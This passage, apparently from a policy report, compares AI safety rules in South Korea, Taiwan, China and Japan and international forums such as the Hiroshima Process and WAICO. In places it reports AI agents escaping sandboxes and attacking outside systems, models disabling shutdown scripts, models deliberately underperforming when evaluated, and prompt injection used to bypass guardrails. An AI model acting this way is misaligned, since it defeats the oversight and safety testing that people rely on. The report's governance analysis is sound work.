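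A ministry notification for operators of high-performance AI, which was out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may partly close this gap. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft Safety Assurance Notice, possibly the same text or an earlier version, that would require developers to report a serious incident within seven days. They would also have to submit the results of their safety measures within three months of confirmation that the rules apply to them, within a month of any major change or new risk, and every year after that. The seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's fifteen days but less strict than the 72 hours in New York's law.

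Haggard and McKinney list incident reporting among the subjects the Korean and Japanese laws address. For Korea, this is much truer of the planned notice than of the statute. In August, they expected the ministry to keep developing its notices and safety guidelines into 2027.

The National Assembly has meanwhile amended the Act, and further changes are due to take effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's notice on the matching amendments to the decree, describes a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI and a procedure for giving some AI products priority in public purchasing. Schwab and colleagues' data from 30 July still show the three conditions in place.

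#### The Korean safety institute

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government research body. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a statutory basis, which the British institute lacks. According to Haggard and McKinney, the ministry was still settling the institute's responsibilities, among other questions, in August 2026.

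Schwab and colleagues found that the institute has no enforcement powers. The Act deals with official investigations separately, in Article 40. If the institute discovered that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, it would have to persuade the ministry to act. Of the eleven jurisdictions in their study with an evaluation body, only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings.

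### Taiwan's sectoral rules

Taiwan's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025, four months after the cabinet approved its draft. The act mainly sets out principles for the government to follow. Schwab and colleagues classify Taiwan as having binding rules for particular sectors but only soft law for AI in general. The rules that companies can be penalized for breaking are in two sectoral statutes.

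The Taiwanese laws that Schwab and colleagues reviewed mainly concern digital services and child safety. Many of the prohibitions require companies to take precautions, and a company that takes them has complied even if the harm still happens. Some name an outside monitor, such as the police or the sector's regulator, which gives them more force than most of the rules the study found elsewhere. But the laws deal with what people do with AI after its release, so a developer could train the world's most powerful model in Taiwan without these laws requiring it to assess whether the model was dangerous.

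Taiwan's general document is the AI Risk Classification Framework of 2026, a soft-law instrument under which the authorities for each sector are to classify AI risks across fifteen domains. Schwab and colleagues count it among the few provisions in their study that deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The framework does not bind developers. South Korea's law does, but it does not name any catastrophic danger.

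Taiwan does not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. The study contradicts itself on whether Taiwan has provisions for evaluating general-purpose models. Its text reports none, but its summary table lists a general AI instrument. The text is probably right, because the study's total of sixteen jurisdictions with evaluation provisions adds up only if Taiwan is left out.

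### What the twenty-jurisdiction mapping shows

This comparison of the laws draws heavily on a study that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. Five researchers searched legal databases, official gazettes and ministry websites in twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July. They kept documents that define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, and documents that respond to risks specific to it. They then divided each document into provisions, usually one per section, and looked for four things: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and the monitoring of them, and reporting of serious incidents. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded an absence.

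The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents, along with 205 absences. Of the provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, including 26 from the EU, 18 from Brazil, 12 from the United Kingdom and eight from South Korea. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own in force.

Japan had 25 provisions, none of them in binding law. Its promotion act is a statute, but Schwab and colleagues found no Japanese statute that sets rules for general-purpose AI in their four areas. South Korea had 16 provisions, half of them binding. It was also the only jurisdiction to have legislated for itself a binding definition, compute threshold and set of duties for model providers. France and Germany have such duties only because EU law applies to them directly.

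These numbers are easy to misuse. The study counts roughly each section of a document as a provision, so a long guideline has more provisions than a short statute. All twelve British provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's provider. Some of Brazil's provisions are rules for its own courts. The share of provisions that bind developers of advanced models is therefore much smaller than 22%.

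The study is also a working paper, which may explain its contradictions about Korea and Taiwan. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that where they report no requirement, their searches may have missed one. Korea is a weak spot because nobody on the team read Korean well. They relied on AI translation, checked it by translating the text back, and sent their findings to an outside expert. Those checks should catch a mistranslated clause more reliably than a document the team never found. For Japan they also had an interview, which is the only source for the point about guidance meaning "obey".

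The comparison is also biased in the EU's favour, because Schwab and colleagues based their four areas partly on the AI Act, which was therefore bound to cover them well. They also counted only what documents require, not whether anyone complies. These limits are a reason not to read much into small differences in the counts. They don't affect the main contrast between Japan and South Korea, which depends on whether a law exists and whom it binds.

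### Two models in five jurisdictions

Imagine that a company releases two models in all of these markets in December 2026. The smaller has 500 billion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens, which by the usual estimate comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger has a trillion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company earns more than US$500 million a year and has no government customers. Its safety duties would look like this:

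| | Smaller model, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Larger model, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the AI Office; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, unless the company rebuts the presumption | The same |
| California | None under SB 53 | Publish a framework on catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| South Korea | None under the high-performance rules | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, but only if it is also state of the art and meets the severity test |
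| Japan | No binding duty; voluntary guidelines | The same |
| Taiwan | No binding duty based on the model's capability | The same |

The smaller model is five times the EU's threshold and half the other two thresholds. The company could release it in all of these places outside Europe without having to submit a safety assessment to any authority.

Korea and California apply the same threshold to the larger model. California's duties to publish and report depend on the amount of computation and the company's revenue. Korea requires risk management throughout the model's life, which is more demanding on paper, but the company might dispute whether the model's effects are severe enough for the duty to apply. Even if the company lost that dispute and did nothing, it would face no sanction during the grace period.

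Japan and Taiwan would treat the two models alike, whatever their size. To sell either one to the Japanese government, the company would have to satisfy the procurement check sheets. If someone in Taiwan used either model to make sexual images of a child, the law would apply to the images and the people who made or spread them, regardless of how many operations went into training the model.

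## What does China require, and what does it mean by AI safety?

China began regulating AI services earlier than Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but as of early December 2026 it had no comprehensive AI law. Its binding rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which tends to write a new set when a new kind of service becomes popular. Most of these rules govern what a service shows the public, and none in force depends on how much computation went into a model.

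### From recommendation algorithms to generative AI

In March 2022, rules took effect for recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which video or news story a user sees next. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations. If a service could sway public opinion, its operator must also file details of the algorithm with the CAC. Rules followed in January 2023 for "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters faces, voices, video and text. Providers must verify users' identities and label output that might mislead people.

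The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep illegal content out of their services. IAPP says China's rules from this period focused mainly on content safety, algorithms and data protection. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally doesn't have to register it, even though an agent can escape from internal tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

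### One chatbot's route to release

A company in China that builds a chatbot must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the CAC before offering it to the public, because a chatbot can influence public opinion. The company can run the assessment itself or pay an outside firm. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published instructions for the assessment in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

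Under the 2024 document, the start-up first checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of 31 listed risks. The start-up then asks the chatbot at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two further tests cover refusals. Out of at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. Out of 300 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, it may refuse no more than 15, so a chatbot that declines to discuss China at all would fail.

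The start-up sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials can test the chatbot themselves. They then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which decides whether to register the model.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion, damaging the country's image or promoting terrorism. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about helping someone build a weapon or about a model escaping control.

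The procedure lets Chinese officials decide on a model before the public can use it, a power that officials in the EU, South Korea and California have not been given. But the decision depends mainly on the chatbot's answers, which are a poor guide to what a model will do when it can act. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a closed testing environment) at the British AI Security Institute. Moonshot could have passed every test in the 2024 document without learning that its model might do this.

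### Labels and artificial companions

Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in each file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to these requirements and to new sector-specific rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps for making videos and images, among those the CAC sanctioned over labels. Chinese authorities have thus penalised AI companies while Korea's sanctions are on hold, but for labelling violations, which have little to do with severe harm.

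China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with chatbots that act as friends or partners. Five bodies issued the rules, including the police ministry and the economic planning agency, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Just Security says they cover services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* notes that providers must give users a convenient way to leave. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that minors may not have virtual partners.

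The stated aims of the rules on anthropomorphic AI services go well beyond protecting lonely users. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest alongside individual rights. A commentary on the rules, Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), mentions information security and emotional dependence in the same sentence.

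### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so Chinese officials don't have to choose between the two meanings as an English translator does. The word appears twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the government's main document on AI risk. The English version translates it as "safety" in the title and "security" in the name of the cybersecurity committee that wrote the document.

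The framework's text is equally broad. One sentence calls for prompt action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. Another passage describes attackers who plant malicious instructions in a model's input to bypass its guardrails and make it produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. The same engineering work that makes a model harder to trick into giving bomb instructions also makes it harder to trick into expressing banned opinions. Spending on political control therefore funds some technical safety, and an outsider who sees only a test score or a budget will find it hard to separate the two.

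The framework also lists as a safety risk a foreign government's use of export controls to cut off chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a column in South Korea's OhmyNews, highlights this item along with ideological security and "cognitive warfare". It concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the framework also deals extensively with technology escaping human control.

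Other countries also define AI safety broadly. Japan's safety institute includes fairness and privacy in its definition. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University comparison of Britain, South Korea, China and Singapore, lists algorithmic bias, privacy leaks and deepfakes as common examples of AI risk. (SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the study.) The Chinese usage is distinctive because it also covers the political order.

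This breadth affects how easily a reader can find the worst dangers. The EU's list of systemic risks explicitly includes weapons and loss of control, but a Chinese scheme described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts risks by where they arise: in models, data and systems, or in cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics. A pathogen and a faulty robot could both come under the physical world.

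### Loss of control and weapons

TC260 has published the framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times, the committee wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

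Version 3.0, from 14 September 2026, is less hypothetical. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether it outruns human foresight and control. A text box describes models that altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working when a user tried to shut them down. It also describes models that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of isolation and hacked outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports, and the last one closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

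The list has included weapons from the start. The 2024 version includes the danger that AI will make it easier for non-experts to design, produce or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the 2025 version includes the spread of knowledge about them. The OhmyNews columnist says version 3.0 includes all the American-style catastrophic risks. In its general principles, TC260 also calls for research into agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, but in the same paragraph it makes AI innovation and development the "first priority".

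None of this binds developers. CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television's news service, explains that the framework is guidance, not compulsory law, although Mills writes that it "mandates" controls on content and data. The guest, the law scholar Wen Yuheng, added that regulators can still judge companies against it. This sounds much like the Japanese expert's remark that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Chinese developers probably have more reason to follow guidance than Japanese companies do, since they need the CAC's approval to release their next chatbot.

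The framework can also become law in stages. OhmyNews' columnist describes it leading to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to the way companies grade their own risks. An appendix on AI agents lists measures that might be adopted this way: a unique identity for each agent, only the permissions it needs, human approval for risky operations, and the removal of its credentials when it is retired.

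### Rules on the way

China is closest to a binding rule about loss of control in its regulation of AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report in The Straits Times, says developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, but mentions no penalty. It also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, expects the standard to be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

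Other work in progress addresses more ordinary concerns. A state-led benchmark for large models covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, or confident false answers (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, July 2026). Measures from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. According to Latham & Watkins, outside experts must review some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. On 2 December the industry ministry proposed a compulsory ethics standard for humanoid robots, which would have to identify themselves as robots and could not encourage emotional dependence (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026).

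A draft rule on exports comes closest to singling out frontier models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls would restrict exports of the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. Training a conventional 2-trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above South Korea's threshold. But many large Chinese models use only some of their parameters at a time and need much less compute.

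ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that China's export controls were only a draft, but companies have had to register the exports they cover since the day of the announcement. A ministry spokesperson justified the plan by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Yet the controls would do nothing about a dangerous model that stays in China, and they would exempt technology already in the public domain. They look more like a way to protect a valuable industry, with safety as a secondary benefit.

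A general AI law still seems some way off. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it was speeding up work on laws to cover AI from development to use. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's report *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* adds that Wang wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, an account of the same briefing by Vietnam's Báo Mới, mentions safety standards covering a model's whole life, with transition periods to ease the burden on companies. Wang gave no date in either account. *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a review of AI in November by the state news agency Xinhua, reports Chinese work on standards but no new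 law.

### CnAISDA and its scientists

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It brings together existing universities and research institutes, and its clearest job when it started in 2025 was to represent China in discussions with foreign experts. It has no legal power to make a developer test or withhold a model. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the association's founding to June 2025, but it had already presented itself in Paris during the AI summit that February.

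MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, chose the statements in its memo to show that China would cooperate, but some are still striking. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist in CnAISDA's leadership, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another CnAISDA leader, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

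MIRI names a third leader, the policy scholar Xue Lan, among those worried about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but it quotes him on a milder concern, about international agreements that are too fragmented to work well. Xue may have more influence on policy than his colleagues because he has chaired a government advisory committee on AI governance.

It is hard to say how far any of the scientists has influenced the rules. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries needed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Two months later, the framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeated that list in the same order. Its wording can be traced to Xi, and its examples to incidents at AI companies. The scientists may have influenced what Xi said, but the documents don't show whether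 they did.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where companies, universities and safety groups know most about frontier risks but governments hold the power to act. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have begun talking publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation. Chinese companies may be a more direct route into policy than CnAISDA, because officials need them to carry out any rule.

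### How serious is the concern?

Sceptics can point out that Chinese speakers addressed many of the best-known warnings to foreigners, at the UN, at Davos or in joint declarations, where China also promotes its own plans for global governance. Events in September 2026 support them. When the heads of American AI companies urged a slower pace, China Daily called their appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a day later he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited the new framework.

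Guo's two statements are compatible, because the Chinese government can believe that AI might escape control and also suspect that its rival's plan for a slowdown would keep China in second place. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. Reuters says Chinese policymakers treat AI as powerful but governable, which would explain why they write standards for agents and show little interest in a pause.

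Diplomacy also doesn't explain China's domestic guidance and standards very well. TC260 published version 3.0 with a full English translation, so it wanted foreign readers. But it launched the document at a national cybersecurity event, and most of the guidance is for people who build, run and use AI in China. The passages on loss of control have become more concrete with each edition. A mandatory standard for AI agents would cost Chinese developers money, and a government that wanted only a good reputation abroad wouldn't need one.

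China's enforced rules are the weakest part of the case that it is a serious safety regulator. A Chinese developer must show before release that its chatbot gives politically acceptable answers, but as of early December 2026 it had no comparable duty to show that the model couldn't help build a weapon or break out of a sandbox. China's concern about extreme risk is probably sincere, but so far it has led mostly to advice. Turning that concern into a requirement would be easier in China than in most places, because the CAC already decides which models reach the public and would only need to add dangerous capabilities to its tests. The agent standard is the first real opportunity to do this. If it requires developers to test for escape and resistance to shutdown, and lets officials block models that fail, its pre-release controls will go further than Article 55 of the EU Act. It could instead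 cover only identity numbers and access permissions, which would help trace an agent after an accident but wouldn't show beforehand that it was dangerous.

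## Have East Asian states been less active in writing international AI safety rules?

Since 2023, Japan, South Korea and China have each led or co-led work on international AI texts that dozens of governments endorsed. Taiwan has led none and is absent from most of the forums. It is therefore wrong to say that East Asia as a whole stayed out of international rule-writing. The claim is more plausible if limited to first writing down the measures against severe harm, and more plausible still if limited to writing rules that carry a penalty for developers.

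Okolo and Raji (2026) express the usual view in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, writing that Western countries, notably the United States and EU members, lead in shaping how the world regulates AI. They make an exception for China, but it concerns computing resources, data and expertise. They are worried about countries that have been poor or marginalised, such as Zambia. That hardly describes Japan or South Korea, so their argument can be right and still have little bearing on either.

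### The Hiroshima Process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima Process that May, after the group's summit in Hiroshima. On 30 October the G7 leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. This was two days before the Bletchley summit opened and more than a year before South Korea or Japan passed an AI law.

The code lists eleven actions for AI developers. They should test their systems before and after release, partly through independent outsiders, and monitor for misuse after release. They should also publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The dangers the G7 named were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and models that copy themselves or train other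 models. The last of these is an early official reference to what is now called loss of control. Other actions, such as protecting personal data and using AI against climate change, have little to do with safety in the sense used here.

Japan chaired the negotiation of the Hiroshima code, in which all the G7 members and the EU took part. It deserves credit for getting them to adopt a common text within six months, but less for the content, much of which came from earlier American commitments. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven American companies on outside testing, the security of model weights, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on capabilities, and the use of AI to address society's greatest challenges. All of these reappear in the Hiroshima code.

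#### Who reports, and what a report proves

Organisations can easily sign up to a voluntary code and then forget it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways to monitor the code's use (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot*, 2024). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting system, which opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

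CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American research group, lists 17 organisations in the first wave of reports on 22 April 2025. Seven are Japanese companies: NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks. The only South Korean organisation is Fayston Preparatory School, and no Chinese developer reported. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also reported, but Meta and xAI did not.

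The participation of seven Japanese companies shows that the Japanese government can get domestic companies to join its own process. It does much less for safety, because none of the seven trains frontier models. The four American developers matter more for safety, but they had already published a good deal about their safety practices.

According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), that September the OECD analysed the reports and concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The conclusion rests on the companies' own accounts. An outsider can read that a developer claims to run adversarial tests, but would need access to the model to learn whether the tests were any good.

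UDLAP, a Mexican university, counted 24 reporting organisations by late 2025. In mid-2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of the framework, partly to help small and medium-sized companies take part, so more of them will probably report. For the risks the G7 named in 2023, though, one report from DeepSeek would be more useful than fifty from small firms that build products on other developers' models.

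#### The Friends Group

Japan has also recruited governments through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which it launched in May 2024 and which is open to states that support the "spirit" of the process. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the EU as members in October 2025. They include South Korea, the United States, India and Singapore, but not China or Taiwan.

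Membership had grown to 66 by March 2026, when the group met in Tokyo. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 members attended and that nine countries sent ministers. Japan was the only G7 country among the nine, which included Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru. The meeting produced an action plan, which members carry out voluntarily. The ministry lists workshops on the OECD's AI principles and on using the reporting framework, led by the ministry, the OECD and Thailand's foreign ministry.

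The group is evidence of diplomatic effort. *Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents it as evidence that the code is spreading beyond the G7 to the Global South, but joining requires almost nothing of a government, and most of the newer members have no developers to whom the code could apply.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Japan, South Korea and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the EU. Taiwan did not take part. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. China's signature was a diplomatic success for Britain, and the declaration remains one of the few statements on extreme AI risk that both China and the United States have signed.

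South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024. At an online session, leaders from ten countries and the EU, including Japan and South Korea but not China, adopted the Seoul Declaration. China attended the ministers' meeting the following day but didn't sign the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. In it, ministers agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, such as when it could help develop weapons or evade human oversight. China had therefore accepted a general warning at Bletchley but held back from a more specific programme six months later. It is unclear whether Chinese officials disliked the statement's content or the group of countries behind it, since the leaders' session had been a gathering of American partners.

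The summit's most important text was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers signed it, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. No Japanese company signed. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

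South Korea's influence on this is hard to separate from Britain's. Seoul widened the agenda from safety to safety, innovation and inclusivity, all three of which are in the declaration's title. The presence of two Korean signatories at Korea's summit is also unlikely to be a coincidence, since Japanese companies dominated the first reports under Japan's process. However, the idea of the frameworks came from the companies and from British and American safety researchers. Anthropic had published its version in September 2023 and OpenAI in December.

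At the Paris summit in February 2025, Japan, South Korea and China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain, which had done most to start the summit series, refused. Judged by signatures alone, the three East Asian states were now more engaged than those two. But the statement mainly concerned inclusion, sustainability and access. Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security, so a government could refuse to sign because it wanted a stronger safety text.

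Japan used the fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, largely to promote the Hiroshima Process. Its communications ministry co-hosted a session on the reporting framework with the OECD and the Indian company Infosys on 17 February, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Two days later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the Friends Group's March meeting in a video message to the summit, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. By then the summits had moved far from their earlier focus on catastrophic harm, and Japan's message about AI use fit their new direction.

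### Experts and safety institutes

One of the two technical projects that came out of the first two summits is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. About thirty governments nominated members to its advisory panel. China, Japan and South Korea each had one member, and Taiwan had none. Bengio and a group of independent experts write the report, so governments can comment on drafts through their nominees but cannot veto the text. Still, Chinese and American nominees on the panel discussed the same draft about loss of control, which did not happen in most of the other groups.

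The second project is the network of AI safety institutes. Ten governments and the EU had agreed in Seoul to link their work on safety science, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Japan and South Korea were founding members, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's safety association, CnAISDA, did not exist when the network began, and it has not joined.

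Schwab and colleagues use the network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after the United States and Britain had removed it from the names of their own institutes. The new name reflects American politics more than the work, since testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Japanese is the same job under either name. But the change does make it easier for members to leave the hardest risks out of the programme.

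Japan and South Korea may gain more influence through the network than through any declaration. Evaluators from smaller institutes help decide how to run a test and what counts as a failure, and a developer that works with several institutes has reason to prefer one common method. Limited capacity restricts this influence, however. Japan's institute is small, so its contribution depends heavily on joint exercises with bigger partners.

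### A treaty negotiated without Korea, China or Taiwan

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues point out that none came from South, Southeast or "continental" East Asia.

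East Asia did have a part in the treaty. The finding excludes Japan because it is an archipelago, but Japan was one of the eleven negotiators and signed the convention on 11 February 2025. Only South Korea, China and Taiwan were missing.

Taking part in the treaty is weaker evidence of engagement in AI safety than the treaty's binding force suggests. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must apply it to their public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. They need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It does not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Because South Korea was absent, it lost a say on human rights law, but probably very little influence over the prevention of catastrophic harm.

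### China's own forums

Xi Jinping announced China's own programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, the same month as the Hiroshima code. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test and assess systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. The first two demands would fit in a G7 document, but the last is aimed at American export controls and, by implication, at groups like the G7.

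Beijing then went to the United Nations, where in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored the US resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which passed that March. China can therefore assemble a very large coalition, but its resolution is about access to the technology and hardly about severe harm. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, covers both, with safety as one of thirteen topics.

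#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day it published the action plan, China also proposed a permanent body. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". At the conference the next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

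The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization are mostly developing countries. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, along with others such as Russia, Brazil and Serbia. The car website Supercar Blondie published a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*, and it matches AsiaOne's regional totals. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

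Neither Japan nor South Korea is among these 37. By November there were 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an Italian newspaper report quoting the Chinese foreign ministry. The lists do not name the 38th, but if Japan or South Korea had signed, it would have been major news in both countries. The Business Times' *Waico*, a commentary from Singapore, notes that no G7 or EU member signed in July and that many in the West think the organisation is for show.

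That judgement may be too quick, because some governments are hedging. At least eight countries belong to both Japan's Friends Group and WAICO: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches at Japan's meeting in March 2026, and both countries signed China's agreement in July. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* suggests that Southeast Asian governments chose according to their development needs and technology partners, and so did not split cleanly into camps. Japan and China are competing for some of the same members, which see no need to choose between them.

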